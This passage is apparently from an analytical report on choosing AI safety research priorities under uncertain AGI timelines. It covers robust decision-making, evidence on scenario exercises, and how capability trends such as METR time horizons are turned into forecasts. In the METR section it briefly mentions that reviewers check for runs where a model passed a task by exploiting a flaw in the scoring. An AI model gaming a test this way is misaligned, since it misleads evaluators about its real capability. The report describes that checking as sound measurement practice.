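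*Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes these failure regions as boxes. A box is a list of limits on the uncertain factors, such as "a change of paradigm before 2032, and a team of fewer than ten people". The program Bryant used starts with a box around all the simulated futures and peels thin slices off its edges, so that failures make up a larger share of the futures left inside. It can restore slices if it has cut too far. Bryant and Lempert published the approach in a journal the following year.

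Bryant judges boxes by three measures. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Interpretability is higher when there are fewer boxes with fewer limits. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box contains 150 runs, of which 120 are failures. Its density is 120/150, or 80%, and its coverage is 120/200, or 60%. A tighter box would usually have higher density and lower coverage, and adding a third or fourth limit would make it harder to interpret. No formula determines how to weigh the three measures, so the program offers many boxes and a person chooses among them.

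One argument for using a computer to search for scenarios is that people do it badly. According to Lempert (2020), scenarios that experts choose by judgement can be ambiguous, biased or inconsistent, may have little to do with the decision, and may not be the small set most useful for making it. There can also be too many combinations to work through by hand. Convergence Analysis puts the limit at about four to six parameters.

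Planners who reach that limit may consider one factor at a time. Convergence Analysis cites Hua and Belfield, who asked whether the European Union could enforce its competition law under different paths of AI development. They had 486 possible combinations and mostly examined each parameter separately. In the California water study, that approach would have missed the danger, since none of the three conditions was enough on its own to make the plan fail.

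A computer can search only the futures that someone has programmed it to generate, so it won't find a change of paradigm if no run includes one.

### Assumption-based planning

A funder without a model can start from the plan itself. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method for doing this for the US Army. Dewar's later book of the same name explains the method's five steps, using a plan for a romantic dinner as an example.

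Planners first list the plan's assumptions: the guest is free on Friday, the restaurant has a table on the patio, the weather is good and the car works. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning events could overturn them. For these they prepare *signposts*, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. They also take *shaping actions* to make an assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table, and *hedging actions* in case it fails, such as asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing a car.

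The eight-year training project rests on several assumptions of this kind: AGI won't arrive in the meantime, developers will still be building the kind of model the group is learning to study, companies will give the researchers access to their models, and the researchers won't leave to work for those companies. The foundation can't do much about when AGI arrives, but it could make access more likely by signing agreements with the companies before it hires anyone. As a hedge, it could ask the group to publish some usable methods by the third year, even if this delays the rest of the work.

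Assumptions that everyone shares are the hardest to see. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the company seemed to be assuming the economy would keep booming. He was taken aback, but agreed that they should think about a downturn. The market fell before they had fully done that. Dewar recommends showing the list of assumptions to outsiders, who may add one that the planners found too obvious to write down. AI safety researchers could show their list to an economist, or to a computer scientist who doubts that neural networks will lead to AGI.

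Dewar admits that no planner can identify every way a plan might fail, but assumption-based planning is quick enough that a small foundation could do it in an afternoon.

### Do RAND's robust investments pass the test?

Sarma and colleagues call some AI policy investments robust across scenarios, and say that these should be priorities whatever a decision-maker believes about timelines. They say other policies make sense only under particular timelines. For example, strict near-term safety requirements assume that AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to helping displaced workers assumes that it isn't.

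The table applies the three invented futures to RAND's main examples of robust investments. The verdicts are rough judgements, not RAND's.

| Investment | Short timelines | Long timelines | Change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | Useful if governments hire now | Useful | Useful if staff can retrain |
| Capacity to evaluate AI systems | Useful if a team is already working | Useful if the team keeps replacing its tests | Depends on how specialised the team is |
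| Better forecasting methods | Mostly too late | Useful | Useful if the methods don't just extend old trends |
| Forums for international coordination | Useful only if they can act quickly | Useful | Useful |
| Safety research | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |

None of them passes unconditionally. "Safety research" is too broad to test because it includes both A and B, which do well in opposite futures. A funder can make almost any priority look robust by describing it generally enough.

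Evaluation capacity is a stronger candidate, but only if it means people and institutions rather than particular tests. Sarma and colleagues describe how quickly tests stop being useful. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the test could no longer separate the best models well. Sarma and colleagues argue that investments in expertise and institutions survive a change of paradigm because they don't depend on one technical design. The 0 for programme C rests on the opposite assumption, that everything the team knows is about present systems. Either could be true of a real team, so a foundation should ask applicants what they would do in the first year after a change of paradigm.

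The shortest timelines are a bigger problem for RAND's classification, because most of its own research agenda would then come too late. Sarma and colleagues reply that the items keep their value as a portfolio. That is true if some items succeed where others fail, but projects that all need several years to produce results would all fail if timelines are that short, so combining them gives no protection.

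Their other, better defence is that building forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary is a far smaller mistake than neglecting infrastructure that turns out to be needed. This argument from regret can justify an investment that fails in one of the futures, as long as the loss there is small. They also recommend starting immediately and favouring work that people can finish quickly.

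### Should funders bet on short timelines instead?

Choosing a robust priority can mean giving up the best possible result. In the example with two futures, C scores 7 in either, while the right bet scores 10. If every funder hedged like this, the field could end up with plenty of adequate work but none that was outstanding in the future that occurred. Critics of hedging argue that money should go to work on the future where one more project would change the outcome most, even if that future isn't the most likely.

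People who make this argument about AI usually prioritise scenarios with short timelines. If AGI is close, few people will have worked on safety by the time it arrives, so each project is a larger share of the total. If it is decades away, later funders will know more about the systems and can fill many of the gaps today's funders leave.

Suppose the foundation gives short timelines a 20% chance. In the two-future example, B then has the highest expected value, 8.2, against 7 for C and 4.4 for A. Now suppose the payoffs measure only how useful the research is, and equally useful research does more good under short timelines because so little else exists. A becomes the best choice only if the research does more than about 5.3 times as much good under short timelines. A foundation that has already included this effect in its payoffs should not count it again.

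Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness does not suit everyone. Entrepreneurs who will risk a lot for great wealth, or leaders who cannot accept their group's present position, may care most about the few futures in which they could make huge gains. A funder who expects AI to end in disaster by default faces a similar choice. If no research priority would give an acceptable result in most futures, the funder may do better to concentrate on the few where research could change the outcome.

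But research doesn't always have the most leverage when timelines are shortest. A project that needs five years has no leverage if AGI arrives before it finishes, and may matter most if AGI arrives in six or seven. Later funders can't fill every gap either. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature, that training people requires sustained support, and that stopping and restarting is costly. If no one pays for slow work now because AGI might be close, funders in 2040 may have plenty of money but no experienced researchers to fund.

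Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against putting more weight on short timelines. In favour, they compare two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments could have to improvise rules. If people prepare in the 2020s and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have spent money early on evaluation, monitoring and skilled staff, but most of these will still be useful.

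The objection is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because anyone can defend one more safety project by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Money spent on speculative futures also can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed early regulation could favour large companies over start-ups, hold back openly available models and weaken defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued.

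Much of this opposing case is about regulation, and a research grant imposes no compliance costs on a start-up. The serious objection for a research funder is opportunity cost, because money spent on one priority can't be spent on another. Sarma and colleagues resolve the debate by recommending actions that have value across scenarios, but that helps only where such actions exist and sacrifice little compared with the best bet. They don't apply this advice evenly themselves, since for security and dangerous capabilities they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, on the grounds that being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early.

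A better reply to the charge of mediocrity is that each funder doesn't have to hedge alone. Sarma and colleagues say something similar about investors: it matters less whether each one is hedged than whether investors as a whole are exposed to enough different timelines. In the example with three futures, one foundation could fund A and another of the same size could fund B. If half the combined budget buys half a programme's payoff, together they score 5.5 under short timelines, 6.5 under long ones and 5.5 after a change of paradigm. Their largest regret is 4.5, compared with 9 or 10 for putting everything into one of the original programmes. Each foundation can specialise in the work it knows best instead of producing a compromise.

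However, nobody is in charge of that division. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If funders read the same forecasts and talk to the same people, they may each conclude that A is the best bet, and B will get nothing. A funder would then have more leverage by funding B, even if it thinks short timelines are more likely, because the first good project on a neglected question usually adds more than the twentieth on a popular one. A foundation should therefore find out who is funding B before it puts all its money into A.

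## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested some of the effects of scenario exercises on judgement, with mixed results. Vivid scenarios make people overestimate how likely the events in them are. But scenario exercises lead people to reconsider investments and prefer more flexible plans, and in one large trial a 45-minute course in scenario thinking slightly improved forecasts. None of these experiments was about choosing AI research.

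### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

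Rating a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The mention of Poland may explain part of the difference between the groups, by reminding the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first never considered. Scenario planners would say that scenarios exist to provide such reminders. But reminders can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when they answer both questions themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers.

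A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about a 33% chance of happening in full. But a reader who reaches the fifth step has just accepted the first four, so they naturally consider only whether the fifth follows, which is 80% likely. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start from 80% and don't reduce it enough. Each new step also supplies a cause for the next, so adding steps makes the story more convincing even though it becomes less likely. Readers are especially likely to overestimate the probability of a single vivid scenario such as *AI 2027*.

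However, 33% is the probability of the exact story, and its ending may be more likely because other events could also lead to it. If there is a 20% chance of reaching the same ending when a step in the story doesn't happen, the ending has a probability of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%. A funder should therefore estimate the probability of the conditions that would make the research useful. For example, verification technology would be useful under any treaty that limits AI training, however the treaty came about.

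Rewording the question can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, instead of what percentage, only 25% of people made the mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that many such biases can disappear when questions are about frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the dispute. A scenario team could ask in how many of 100 possible futures each step happens, but a quarter of its members might still make the mistake.

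A story can change people's expectations without much detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

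### How splitting up a future inflates it

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost 20 years scoring experts' predictions, tried a scenario exercise on some of them and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One question was whether Canada would break up. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. When Tetlock then asked for probabilities for many more specific paths, which combined election and referendum results with economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the average total rose to 1.58.

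It rose to 2.09 among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. Foxes were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise most affected foxes who specialised in the topic, and it raised the probabilities people gave to events that didn't happen.

Organisers often end such an exercise by having people adjust their probabilities to add up to one, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose the foundation gives short timelines a 20% chance and long timelines 80%. It then writes four scenarios with short timelines and judges each 15% likely, which makes 60%. Adding the 80% for long timelines gives 140%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves short timelines at 60/140, or 43%. In the earlier example with two futures, this would make evaluation capacity the best choice by expected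 value instead of foundational theory, although the foundation has learned nothing new about AI. Tetlock found that even after this kind of correction, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenario exercises than the impossible totals. Tetlock ran the exercise on only two topics, Canada and the Japanese economy, and Canada stayed together. Any exercise that made experts take a break-up more seriously was going to lower their scores on that question, and the same exercise might have helped before a real upheaval. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens. A foundation can guard against this error by agreeing on a probability for short timelines before anyone writes a scenario, and then dividing it among the scenarios.

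### Effects on confidence

Scenario planners often say that their method cures overconfidence. The evidence most often cited is *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), in which MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margin and market share after working with scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that the method uses one bias to counteract another. People's ranges are usually too narrow, but scenarios make extreme outcomes seem more likely through the conjunction fallacy, which widens the ranges. This helps only if the two errors are of similar size, and for Tetlock's foxes the effect of the conjunction fallacy was far too large.

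*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) found the opposite. In that study, 186 people read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago, over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading two didn't reduce the effect. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker didn't. However, Schoemaker's students were forecasting things they knew more about.

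Neither result shows whether judgement improved. Wider ranges are better only if the earlier ones missed the true value too often, and nobody could check 50-year forecasts when the experiment ended.

### Effects on decisions

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts giving advice on real investments. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which were deciding on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies chose participants for their knowledge, including company heads, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each person judged a list of investments at the start, again after spending a morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing how the investments fared in the other scenarios.

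In an exercise at an ocean port, experts had changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence barely changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4%. After the morning session, changed judgements tended to follow the scenario the expert had worked on. When an investment was useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, and when it was wasteful, 69% were against it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only about 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% across the whole group.

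A foundation that gives each programme officer a different scenario should therefore expect them to come back with different priorities. Discussion across scenarios might correct this, so dropping it when time runs short would be a mistake. The information people bring with them also matters. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which seeing real but one-sided views of the business environment could dramatically change the futures that managers, executives and postgraduates imagined. A workshop on AI held in the week of an impressive new model might produce different scenarios from one held a month earlier.

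The third workshop is the most relevant to research funding because it measured a preference for flexibility. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside a general fund. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. For a research funder, the flexible choice might be to fund a team that can change its topic instead of an eight-year project with a fixed plan.

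These workshops had no control group, since the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had similar effects. The questionnaire also described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. No one will know for decades whether the flexible strategies were better.

Experiments with students and games have tighter controls but are further from real decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* measured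 choices in a business simulation where players had to change strategy to succeed. Imagining several futures helped players switch, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Because the game was designed to make switching the right choice, it can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon a strategy that still works.

Companies that use scenarios have some success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario called "Brave New World" with convincing managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. But nobody knows whether the managers would have invested without it. Phadnis and colleagues also mention a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

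### Effects on accuracy

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment from its first year (2011–12), in which researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

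Forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. The table gives simple averages across people who worked alone, saw other people's forecasts or worked in teams, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

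| Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over all 85 questions that year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both. Nearly all the benefit of scenario training in the table came in the first week, when the average score was about 9% better. Perhaps imagining alternatives helps most before there is much news to go on. In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

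This result conflicts less with Tetlock's than it seems to, because the course taught scenario thinking together with a warning about the exact error his experts had made. It is also unclear how far the ranking of the two courses applies to AGI. Probability training relies on similar past events, which forecasters of AGI don't have, and the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

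### Combining scenarios with scored questions

If scenarios help people consider more possibilities but distort their probability estimates, planners could use scenarios to find questions and leave the probabilities to forecasters. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods to improve US national security planning. But a question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to settle anything important. CSET's *Future Indices* describes Tetlock's solution of asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers together make a scenario more or less plausible.

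For example, suppose the foundation considers fast progress and a plateau equally likely. It estimates a 70% chance that any AI model will pass a certain test by next June if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if there is a plateau. If a model passes, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or 78%. If none does, it falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40), or 27%. The answers to several such questions could change the probability further, but two questions about nearly the same test should count as little more than one.

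Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus turned this idea into a procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions, keeping those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. They then work forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsider their assumptions when a question has a surprising answer. One worked example maps questions about how the AI field will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products.

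Sarma and colleagues also want to combine the methods, and would add conditional questions. Forecasters could estimate the chance that companies will adopt a new safety test by 2028 if a foundation funds its development, and the chance if it doesn't. The foundation could then see how much difference forecasters expect the grant to make, which it couldn't learn from a single forecast of 20%. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the foundation will either fund the work or not.

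No one appears to have published a test of whether the combined method improves forecasts or decisions about AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which did the work on the procedure, has closed and is now a read-only archive.

### The missing test

No study seems to have followed a research portfolio chosen with scenarios and compared it with one chosen without them. Most of the experiments lasted a day or less, and many participants were students. Phadnis and colleagues called for a study of organisations that use scenarios continually, as Shell does, since repeated use may have different effects from a single workshop.

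A large funder could test this on a small scale. It could randomly assign half of its review panels to a scenario exercise before they rank a set of proposals, and have the other half discuss the same proposals for the same amount of time without scenarios. Within months, the funder would know whether the exercise changed the rankings. To find out whether it improved them, the funder would need to ask both groups for forecasts about the proposed projects, such as whether a new test will still distinguish between the best models in two years, and score the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

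## How is a trend in AI capability turned into a forecast?

To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, forecasters need a number that measures each model's ability, the rate at which that number has been growing, and a target value. They work out how many doublings separate the newest model from the target and multiply by the doubling time. The inputs are hard to get right, and small changes in them can move the forecast date by years. METR's time horizon is a good example to work through because METR publishes its data and analysis code.

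### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.

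*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Human times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. When METR introduced the current task set in early 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

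METR then runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Next, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model generally has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

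Suppose a model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% time horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is about 13 minutes. Its predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is 24%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

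METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But some longer tasks could also be about equally hard. If one-week and one-month tasks were, horizons would suddenly jump when models reached that range.

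### From time horizons to a date

The next step is to plot the leading models' time horizons, h, against their release dates, d, and fit a straight line in log scale:

log₂ h = a + b × d

If d is in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 12/b is the doubling time in months. The forecast date for reaching a target horizon H is d = (log₂ H − a)/b. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, which METR found fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

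METR first reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025. When it revised its tasks in early 2026, its estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but more recent models had improved faster. The table extends three trends from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 | Time from Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour horizon |
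|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 12.5 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 8.5 months |

The choice of starting year changes a forecast for one year ahead by a factor of almost five. A more recent starting year picks up changes in the trend sooner but leaves fewer models to fit. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the trend since 2024.

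Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper.

Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give each trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of the horizon at the end of 2026, made when the longest measured was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. The forecast used a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

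Errors in measuring the horizons often affect a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. METR (2026) says its estimates have typically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for recent models. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, correcting the error would leave the slope unchanged and make every forecast date one doubling time later. If the estimated doubling time were 50% too short, the error in the forecast date would grow with the distance to the target.

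ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although many rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for this uncertainty, and for failed human attempts, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that moves a forecast by about five months. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would also make the doubling time wrong. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to its best engineers.

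Extending the trend line is getting harder to justify because METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the second half of its title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple model of this kind, each AI model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

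1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose an old model scores 40% on an easy test and a newer one scores 90%. On a hard test, the newer model scores only 10%, and the latest model scores 60%. If s is 1 for both tests, each model's ability is 2.6 higher than the previous one's, so the latest model is 5.2 above the old one. The old and latest models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the middle model took both.

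The drawback of Epoch's index is that its units have no everyday meaning, so people can't picture 14 points the way they can picture a day's work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index, unlike a time horizon, isn't tied to anything outside the tests.

Epoch estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Forecasters convert points into hours using a rule of thumb that Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days.

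This almost exactly matches METR's 131 days since 2023, but the match is weak confirmation because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements. The rule is more useful for models that METR's tasks can no longer measure. Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models are at 30–40 hours. That estimate depends on the rule holding well beyond the models used to find it. Naam also argues that AI agents manage only far shorter tasks in companies' everyday work.

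### What trends in computing power add

*Compute*, the computing power used to train AI models, is an input to progress and doesn't measure ability. It is still useful to forecasters because companies have to build data centres and buy chips before they can train larger models. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value because these trends follow from hardware economics.

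Forecasters can also use compute to estimate what would happen if the inputs changed. Suppose time horizons have doubled every seven months while training compute grew fivefold a year, or doubled every 5.2 months. Each doubling of the horizon then corresponded to about 1.35 doublings of compute. If a chip shortage cut compute growth to 2.5-fold a year, and other sources of progress slowed in proportion, horizons would double about every 12 months. A forecast based only on release dates would still predict a doubling every seven months.

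The other sources of progress may not grow at the same rate as compute, though. Infobae reports that METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, but stressed how uncertain that share is. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration. Many forecasters therefore use *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, a new training method that gets the same result with half the compute doubles effective compute.

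### How fast the error grows

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance K². The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large drop in cost one year lowers the expected cost in every later year.

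A forecaster who doesn't know the drift can estimate it from the average of the last m yearly steps. To forecast t years ahead, the forecaster adds t times that average to the latest value. Two things can then go wrong:

- The t future shocks are unknown, and together they have a variance of tK².
- The estimated drift is off by an amount with variance K²/m. This mistake is repeated in each of the t years, so it contributes t²K²/m.

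If the shocks are independent, the variances add up:

error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

With five past steps, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead and 10K² five years ahead. The standard error, the square root of the variance, nearly triples from 1.1K to 3.2K. Most of the error comes from future shocks until t equals m, and from having the wrong growth rate after that.

The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same few steps, which makes the true range even wider. With five steps, a 95% range should extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual two.

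The forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Under this formula, that range implies a standard error of about 0.84 doublings at one year, and so a K of about 0.77. Five years ahead, the standard error would be 2.4 doublings, or a factor of more than five in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that is an error of about 17 months either way in the date a given horizon is reached.

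Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data for 53 technologies by making forecasts from past years, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the method predicted, and once rescaled, errors from very different technologies followed the same distribution. But the shocks were correlated from one year to the next, so the simple formula made the forecasts look more reliable than they were.

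Suppose each year's shock includes half of the previous year's surprise, while its variance stays at K². Good years then tend to come in runs. A run of good years before the forecast makes the estimated drift too high, and a run afterwards moves the outcome further from the forecast. For a forecast five years ahead based on five past steps, the error variance rises from 10K² to 15.6K², which makes the standard error about a quarter larger.

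It is unclear how well the result carries over to AI. The 53 technologies had falling costs over long periods, while the time-horizon trend goes back only to 2019 and depends on tests that METR has already revised once. The formula also assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes.

Forecasters who extend METR's straight line, by contrast, treat a model that lands above it as a temporary deviation. If a new model's horizon is twice what the line predicted, they expect later models to fall back towards the line. Someone who uses a random walk instead starts from the new model and expects every later milestone one doubling time sooner. Part of such a gap is probably measurement error, which won't last, so the best forecast is likely to fall between the two.

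### A forecast from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used to base its forecast on time horizons. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If the required horizon could be anywhere from one month to ten years, the range covers almost seven doublings, or four years at one doubling every seven months.

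They now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially. If the present uplift is u, the gain doubles every T months and the Automated Coder needs an uplift of U, then

months to go = T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

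| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
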